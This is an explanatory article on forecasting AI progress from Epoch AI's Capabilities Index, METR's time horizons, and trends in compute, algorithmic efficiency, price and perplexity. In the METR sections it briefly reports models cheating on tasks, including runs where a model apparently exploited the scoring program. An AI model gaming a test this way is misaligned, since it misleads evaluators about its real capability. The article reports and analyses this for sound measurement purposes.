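Epoch AI had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Its program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on extreme values helps determine a slope when the scores leave it uncertain, as in the example. The fit takes a few seconds.

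The program uses no release dates or information about training compute, so the steady rise in capability over time is a finding, as it is with METR's time horizons.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The predictions account for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. But a single number can't show that two models have different strengths, and the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An earlier Epoch analysis found a second dimension in the same data and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

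The method has other weaknesses. It uses a benchmark's average score instead of the results on individual questions, which many developers don't publish. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts as one result. Splitting it into two tests of similar difficulty would double its influence on the scale, although the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch also thinks the method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

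The ECI applies the same formula to data that Epoch keeps updating. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the version in use since November 2026, which is Bayesian. It produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, rather than a single best fit. A model's published ECI is the average of the plausible values for its capability, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The new version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they vary by about 4 points when it is 95%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, which excludes models that have only scored at the floor or ceiling.

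WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (the first version of the puzzles) have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, so comparing them shows how much the slope matters. The last row assumes that the frontier keeps rising at 14.2 ECI points a year, the rate of the line through thirteen reasoning models.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
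| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time to go from 20% to 80% | about 2.4 years | about 11 months |

A steep benchmark separates similar models well but saturates quickly. By the same arithmetic, scores on a test with ARC-AGI's slope take about two years to go from 5% to 95%. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose through slightly more than that range in fourteen months. Either its slope is much steeper, or models improved faster at mathematics than in general. In July 2025, even the best model scored near zero, so the scores gave almost no information about the slope. Even a good forecast of general capability would not have been enough to predict when models would saturate the benchmark.

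### The forecast to October 2028

Epoch AI used a longer series to fit a straight line to the models that set capability records. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On this original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so a year of progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The paper extends the line by three years, in what it calls a naive forecast, and reaches about 4.4 in October 2028. Its text gives the increase as 1.65 units, but its chart caption gives 1.8, which fits the total of 4.4 better. The difference is small, equal to about three months of progress. An increase of 1.8 units is roughly twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

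One of these units is about 24 ECI points, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI. With this conversion, the paper's trend is about 13 points a year, and its forecast for October 2028 is an ECI of 189 with the smaller increase or 193 with the larger one. Extending the line through the thirteen reasoning models, which uses data up to June 2026, gives about 195 for the same month, so newer models have raised the forecast only slightly.

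The interval for the slope alone allows an increase of between 1.35 and 2.0 units over three years if the trend continues. The paper says it might not, because training compute could grow more slowly or AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. Reasoning models had already changed the pace once, and a line drawn just before they appeared would have been slightly too low a year later.

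Epoch also suggests extrapolating in the other direction, from the index to a single benchmark that few models have been tested on. A benchmark's peculiarities matter most here. If a test depends heavily on vision, for example, a model with a high general score can still do badly on it. Epoch advises checking for such peculiarities first, and says that extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may work better when there are any.

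### Values and rates in 2026

The September 2026 table from Epoch AI includes these frontier values:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | 120.78–130.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | None (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | None (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 |
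| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |

Epoch later gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167. The thirteen-model line is at about 165 on Astra's release date, so Astra was no further above the trend than some earlier models had been. Epoch calculated this score before the switch to the Bayesian method.

Epoch AI explains that each interval describes a model's position relative to the two fixed models. Intervals tend to be narrow for models tested on many of the same benchmarks as those two, and are widest for weak, early models. In the September table, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, a small open model from April 2023, scores 54 with an interval almost 40 points wide.

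The wide intervals make early rates of progress uncertain. Based on GPT-4's score, the frontier rose by 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but across GPT-4's interval the rate ranges from zero to about 7 points a year. Using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

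Old scores also change when new results arrive. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a model's ECI can change even if no one has retested it. OpenAI's o3-pro had a score of 148.75 in an earlier Epoch AI table and has 147.51 in the September one. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported its score as 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro's as 160. By September both had risen by about a point and a half, which is more than a month of progress at the trend rate. The two models stayed in the same order, but a forecaster who fitted the line in June would have started from a lower frontier.

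Developers can influence the scores too. They may publish only their best results, or train a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI reduces the first problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it has no similar remedy for the second. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between open and closed models.

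### Whether every point is worth the same

The ECI's units are arbitrary, but they don't affect the date at which an extrapolated trend reaches a target, because changing the units multiplies the slope and the distance to the target by the same factor.

A more serious objection from critics is that benchmark scores alone don't establish that equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements. To say that AI progress is linear or has sped up, a forecaster needs the step from 130 to 140 to represent the same improvement as the step from 150 to 160. The logistic function determines how much capability a given rise in score represents, and Epoch chose it because it is simple and roughly matches how benchmark scores usually rise.

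The choice of curve relating capability to test score can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. If three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 80% and 95% on one test, the logistic function makes the second year's gain in capability 12% larger than the first year's. With the bell curve's cumulative function, another common S-shaped curve, the second gain is 5% smaller. With the complementary log-log function, an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%, it is 26% smaller.

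A large collection of overlapping tests limits how much a forecaster can stretch or compress parts of the scale and still fit the data. If all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape and differ only in difficulty and slope, assuming the wrong shape will make predictions consistently too high in some places and too low in others. But there is no strong reason for all benchmarks to share one shape. If each can have its own, the scores establish only the order of the models by capability, and this limit no longer holds.

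The choice of tests can also distort the scale. People design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, and often around the skills that developers are trying to improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If many reasoning tests enter the index just as developers start training reasoning models, the general scale shifts towards the new models' strengths, which produces some of the apparent acceleration. The formula can't correct for this because it allows for only one kind of capability.

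Epoch AI agrees that absolute values and absolute slopes are meaningless, but maintains that the scale is linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It therefore takes a change in slope to indicate faster or slower progress. Other things people care about, it adds, need not be linear in ECI points. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show where a model is stronger or weaker than its general score suggests. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. When Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed, it used METR's time horizons and a mathematics index as well as the ECI.

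This reply addresses the complaint about arbitrary numbers but is weaker on equal steps, since calling the scale linear restates the assumption in dispute. The other measures help somewhat, but the mathematics index consists of benchmarks that are also in the ECI. The straightness of the recent trend is still useful for forecasting. This procedure, applied to these tests, has produced steady gains for two years, and a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what a point represents. The trend is much weaker evidence that AI itself has improved by equal amounts each year.

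Some uses of the index avoid the problem because they rely only on the order of the models, which stretching the scale would not change. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.33. The frontier passed that level in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. Its 90% interval corresponds to a lag of roughly three to seven months.

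A forecaster can also convert a predicted ECI back into test scores. Based on Epoch's difficulty and slope values, we should expect a model with an ECI of 162.5, Claude Fable 5's level, to score about 80% on WeirdML, and a model at 170 to score about 88%. The same increase in ECI should raise the ARC-AGI score only from 97% to 99%. The WeirdML prediction is the better one to check because ARC-AGI scores are already near the maximum.

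## Measuring progress in human working time

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, while the ECI uses arbitrary units. Readers can picture two hours of a programmer's work, but they need a table to interpret a gain of ten ECI points. However, the horizon depends on how accurately METR has timed people, and errors in those times affect every extrapolation from it.

### From task results to a time horizon

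METR first times software engineers as they attempt each task, typically with about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which averages the times on a logarithmic scale (for one hour and four hours, it is two hours). For 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

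Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. The time the model takes doesn't count. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

- *p* is the model's chance of completing a task.
- *t* is the human time for the task.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

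When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Solving for the task length at another success rate *q* gives

horizon at *q* = *h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For 80%, this is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. The logits of these rates are 1.39 and −1.39, a drop of 2.77. The longer tasks are 16 times as long, and ln 16 is also 2.77, so *β*, the ratio of the two, is 1. The curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240), or 60 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a *β* of 0.6, roughly the value for Claude Opus 4.6, the same 50% horizon would mean an 80% horizon of six minutes.

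Real results don't lie exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks. Eight runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on eight different tasks, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its runs on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%.

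The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, that is mostly one finding reported twice. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves at tasks it passes 20% of the time, because the extra successes flatten the curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% values are wrong by an order of magnitude.

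### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

A simple formula separates the errors that matter for a growth rate from those that don't:

measured horizon = *c* × (true horizon)^*k*

On a logarithmic scale, *c* raises or lowers the whole trend line and *k* multiplies its slope.

An error in *c* could be large. METR's times reflect generally skilled programmers, and Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster at every task, all horizons in specialist time would be a tenth as long. The forecast date for reaching a fixed target would then be 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at a doubling time of four months.

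An error in *k* arises when the mistake grows with task length. Suppose METR's human times are right for one-minute tasks and twice too long for 16-hour tasks, and the error grows evenly with the logarithm of task length. Then *k* is 1.10, and a measured doubling time of 120 days should be 132. The effect is small because the error is spread over ten doublings. But if the human times are right up to four hours and the whole error builds up between four and 16 hours, two real doublings look like three, so a measured doubling time of 120 days in that range should be 180. An error confined to the longest tasks can therefore make progress seem to speed up just as models reach them.

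The definition of the horizon can also change the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post that uses METR's human data, replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with the human success rate on tasks of the same length. Its horizon is the longest task length at which the AI model still succeeds more often than the human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

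Both rates could be right. People, like AI models, fail more often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is the task length at which their two falling success curves cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small rise in the AI curve moves the crossing a long way. A human curve about 72% as steep as the AI curve is enough to shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. The crossing is therefore very sensitive to errors in either slope, and it has no finite value once a model is more reliable than people at every task length. METR's fixed threshold is safer to extrapolate, although it doesn't show when AI overtakes people.

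### Two revisions that changed the slope

When METR adopted a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the description or human time of 53 others. It changed or removed tasks mainly because they had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the original GPT-4's fell. Over the 877 days between their releases, the old values imply a doubling time of 188 days, and the new values imply 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better but accepts that the set measures a slightly different quantity.

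METR changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR attributes a relatively small share of the overall change to the software.

The new doubling time for models since 2023 is within the old one's 95% interval. This is limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old set. Replacing or revising only part of the set shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

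The statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also affected the slope. METR's program had included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most tasks, so its curve is still above 50% at typical task lengths. Flattening the curve makes it reach 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. A weak model's curve is already below 50% at typical lengths, so flattening it makes the estimated horizon too short.

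For recent models, the correction of up to a fifth equals up to about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Combining January's values for old models with later values for new ones mixes two methods, so it is better to download the whole series again after each correction.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its first time horizons took people eight hours or less. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

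A small example shows why this matters once models pass most tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of its two-hour tasks and METR has twenty eight-hour tasks, each run once. The logistic curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| Eight-hour tasks passed | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 10 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 14 hours |
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 24 hours |

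One extra pass raises the estimated horizon by ten hours, and one extra failure lowers it by four, so the uncertainty is larger upwards than downwards. Each value is an extrapolation because the horizon is longer than any task in the example.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a similarly lopsided range, with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

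Short tasks also affect the estimate. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much flatter. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

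Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR held back whole families of tasks and predicted their results from the others, a logistic curve with a single *β* for all models worked best. Based on METR's figures, this method would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Errors in the human times also affect the newest models most. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are too long on average, because they include shorter tasks that METR overestimated, such as a task that truly takes about five hours but is recorded as taking eight. The horizons of models that can do those tasks are therefore too long on average as well.

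Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added more random noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Even so, the pattern suggests that noise in the human times could distort a line fitted through the newest models. A 36% reduction is 0.65 doublings, or about two and a half months of apparent progress at a four-month doubling time.

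Evaluators must also choose how to count runs in which the model cheated, and with so few long tasks, that choice can change the estimate considerably. If one of the 13 passes in the example came from exploiting the scoring program, counting it as a pass gives a horizon of 24 hours, dropping the run gives 19 and counting it as a failure gives 14. METR had to make this kind of choice for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not consider its figures for the model to be robust.

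METR gave a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the true value is higher, treating this bound as an ordinary measurement in a least-squares fit makes the line too flat and the forecast too late. The forecaster can instead leave Mythos Preview out and check afterwards that the line doesn't contradict the bound, or use a statistical method that handles bounds.

### Tasks of different lengths and similar difficulty

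METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline could not fall, so longer tasks could not become easier on average. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, as in an item response model, so that two tasks with the same human time could differ.

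The curve rises almost steadily, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly more difficult for AI. A slight improvement in ability can therefore move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by predicting results on task families they had left out. Both versions did better than the straight-line method, with one *β* for all models, on each of 12 scores. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the differences for individual models were usually too small to be sure of. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves.

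This changes how to read the trend more than it changes the latest horizons. Models from the GPT-4 era are in or near the flat region, and some of their new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-4 also largely sets the slope of a fit starting in 2023, as the five-model example showed. A forecaster should therefore try fits that start at horizons above 30 minutes, although that leaves only models since late 2024.

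Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), and more closely than the spline's horizons do. METR's straight-line method may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures time. If so, the series is more useful for extrapolating progress than for predicting when models will do tasks of a particular length, which requires an accurate conversion to human time.

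The conversion is least certain for tasks longer than the current 30-hour maximum, where forecasters most want to use it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why these tasks must follow the same line as shorter ones. If difficulty levels off after 30 hours, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while ability keeps growing.

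### The human sample

The best-known criticism of METR's chart is about the tasks and the people who set the human times. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require care with limited resources and seldom penalize mistakes. METR itself lists these differences from real work. Witkin's stronger criticism is that METR took the human times from a very small, biased group of its peers, and was less open about this than about the tasks.

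METR's own figures support part of that complaint, particularly for long tasks, where it has human times for five of 31. The effect on the growth rate depends on the kind of bias. If METR's testers are slower than typical engineers by the same factor on every task, the bias changes the estimated level but not the growth rate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times matter. The forum post, published on November 29 with code written almost entirely by AI, allows for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the guesses METR used when nobody succeeded. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves moved much more:

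| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Including their random uncertainty | Intervals 14% wider |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28 to 47% longer |
| Shifting all times by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Counting people's failed attempts lengthens the horizons, because METR averages the times of only those who succeeded. If one person finishes a task in an hour and three others give up, the average is still one hour, which understates the task's difficulty. METR's adjustment for noise shortens the horizons, so the published figures are not necessarily too high.

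A factor of 2.3 in the level is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by a little over five months at a doubling time of 131 days. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date that much only for a target 12 doublings away. For a target five doublings away, such as going from five hours to a working month, it shifts the date by about two months. Over the next few years, uncertainty about the level can therefore shift a forecast date more than the uncertainty these tests found in the doubling time.

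ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than the measured times, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. The reanalysis is good evidence that Witkin's objection to the sample doesn't by itself overturn the doubling time, but it doesn't address his objection to the tasks, because it uses the same ones.

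In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR had looked for a similar trend in scientific questions, self-driving, computer use and other fields. It called the individual results noisy but found that together they pointed to a similar trend. Witkin replied in Transformer that these results are not independent confirmations, because many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models for all of these tests. Such training could cause a slope error by making scores rise faster than the models' ability to do other work.

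The time a task takes humans also predicts AI success poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. The relationship is strong on METR's software tasks, so the horizon is a reasonable measure for software, but it is doubtful that it carries over to other jobs.

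### The longer tasks of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with a new set of tasks (TH2). The set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the previous one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The new set also adds more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement, and models did worse on these.

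*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time of about 110 days falls between METR's earlier figures of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. The tasks have changed, so the new figure doesn't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down since January.

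Naam describes a rule of thumb in which about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR tested. As a rough check, the reasoning models' trend of 14.2 points a year would then give a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is close to 3.6 months, but the agreement is only modest support because METR's horizons are among the inputs to the ECI.

If a work week means 40 hours, a working month of 167 hours is 2.06 doublings away. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, counting from Astra's release in early September 2026, that point falls in April 2027. "About a work week" is imprecise, and the date would move to June with a starting value of 30 hours or to March with 50 hours. All three dates are within the range from February 2027 to July 2028 that METR's January data gave for the same target.

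Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but they make human times much more expensive to collect. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, almost a month of one engineer's work, and METR's average uses only the attempts that succeed. As horizons grow, METR will have to time fewer people per task or rely more on estimates, unless its budget for human testing grows as fast as horizons do.

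## Extrapolating inputs: compute, efficiency, price and training loss

Measuring AI inputs is cheaper than timing engineers on week-long tasks. Inputs have natural units, such as dollars, watts and arithmetic operations, so a tenfold rise in training compute means the same thing in 2012 as in 2026. The records are also long. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, a market commentary by Heffernan that collects Epoch's figures, reports that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. But a forecaster who extends an input series still has to estimate what the inputs will produce, and that estimate is much less certain than the growth rates.

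### Training compute

Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It has also split the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018 into more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer training runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). These multiply to only 3.6 times a year, probably because the two estimates cover different years and models. Over two years, compute would grow 25-fold at the higher rate and 13-fold at the lower one.

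Nobody seems to have published estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so applying the fivefold rate to late 2026 is already an extrapolation.

The series had an earlier break when GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI got more out of post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on a large amount of text. Scaling up post-training takes time and data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. GPT-5 causes a drop in a series that tracks the training compute of the most capable models, but it doesn't appear in a series of compute records.

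Chip sales are easier to track than secret training runs. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) measures the computing power sold each quarter, and *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) measures the total available. The other rates in the table are from Heffernan.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
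| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3 times | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers | 1.34 times | Up to 2025 |

If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. The largest training runs can't forever grow faster than the world's supply of chips.

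### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Nobody can observe this saving directly, because new models usually have both better algorithms and more compute. Epoch AI separates the two with this equation:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability on Epoch's original scale, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms.

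Epoch estimates *k* from families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe and different amounts of compute. The average is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Epoch then calculates *b* for each frontier model and finds that it rises by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, which is where the sixfold yearly saving comes from.

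The result is very sensitive to *k*, because *k* is in the exponent. The table shows the result when Epoch uses one family at a time. The last column follows the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable ones.

| Family used | *k* | Yearly saving, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly saving, best algorithms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) | 8 times (6–10) |
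| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) | 4 times (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) | 30 times (20–40) |

Epoch is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but found no strong reason to drop them. The method also assumes that new algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If they help large models more than small ones, there is no single rate to extrapolate.

Some of the "algorithmic" gain may come from better data. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarises a small-scale comparison of public training recipes from 2019 to 2025, which found that data accounted for most of the progress. A forecaster who expects good data to run out should therefore be more cautious about extending the efficiency trend than one who attributes it to better design.

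By Epoch's estimates, compute and better algorithms each contribute about half of the capability trend. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, and better algorithms add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the measured 0.55, but this doesn't confirm the split, because Epoch defines *b* as the part of the trend that compute doesn't explain. With the *k* from LLaMA 3.1, compute accounts for only about a third of the trend.

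### Price at a fixed capability

The estimate that AI gets 13 times cheaper each year comes from Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. They counted the full cost per question, including how many tokens the model used. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the million tokens. The cost per question fell by about 47% a quarter.

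How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on how new the capability is. Costs fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, these rates would reduce costs by factors of 75 and less than 5, respectively. This difference alone could explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, estimates that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

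Price is also a poor measure of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews a breakdown of the fall in price for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Cheaper hardware lowers the price by a factor of about 1.3 a year and better algorithms by a factor of 3.22 (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), which combine to a factor of about 4. Larger falls also reflect how developers set prices and their willingness to spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run.

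Competition can move prices much faster than technology does. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that the price businesses actually paid OpenAI per million tokens had fallen 38% since August 1. At that rate, the price would fall more than 80-fold in a year, so five weeks of data from a price war are a poor basis for extrapolation.

Price per token and price per task can move in opposite directions, because

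cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

and newer models often write much longer answers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices. For the same model over time, the price per token fell by about 7% a year. After adjusting for the rising quality of the models on sale, the fall was about 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Per completed task, Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall.

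*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows how this can happen. The median cost of a fully correct answer fell from 5.2 cents for models from before 2026 to 3.9 cents for those since July, because cheaper models now get the questions right. But the cost of a correct answer to any one question rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The cost of reaching a given overall score still fell sharply.

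The cost per task can also fall while the posted price stays the same. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same basic token prices as the model it replaced and produces 10 to 30% more output. Yet its cost per task is 31% lower, at $0.72 instead of $1.05. One reason is a larger discount for rereading stored text, which the model does constantly during long tasks.

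Emberson and Roodman's series is the right one for forecasting what a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model will pay for a fixed test score. Few companies do this, so most companies' bills will fall more slowly, if at all.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining, the initial stage of training. Developers usually keep this measure of progress secret.

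A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or the training loss when they measure it on training data. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of company code held out from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

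The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
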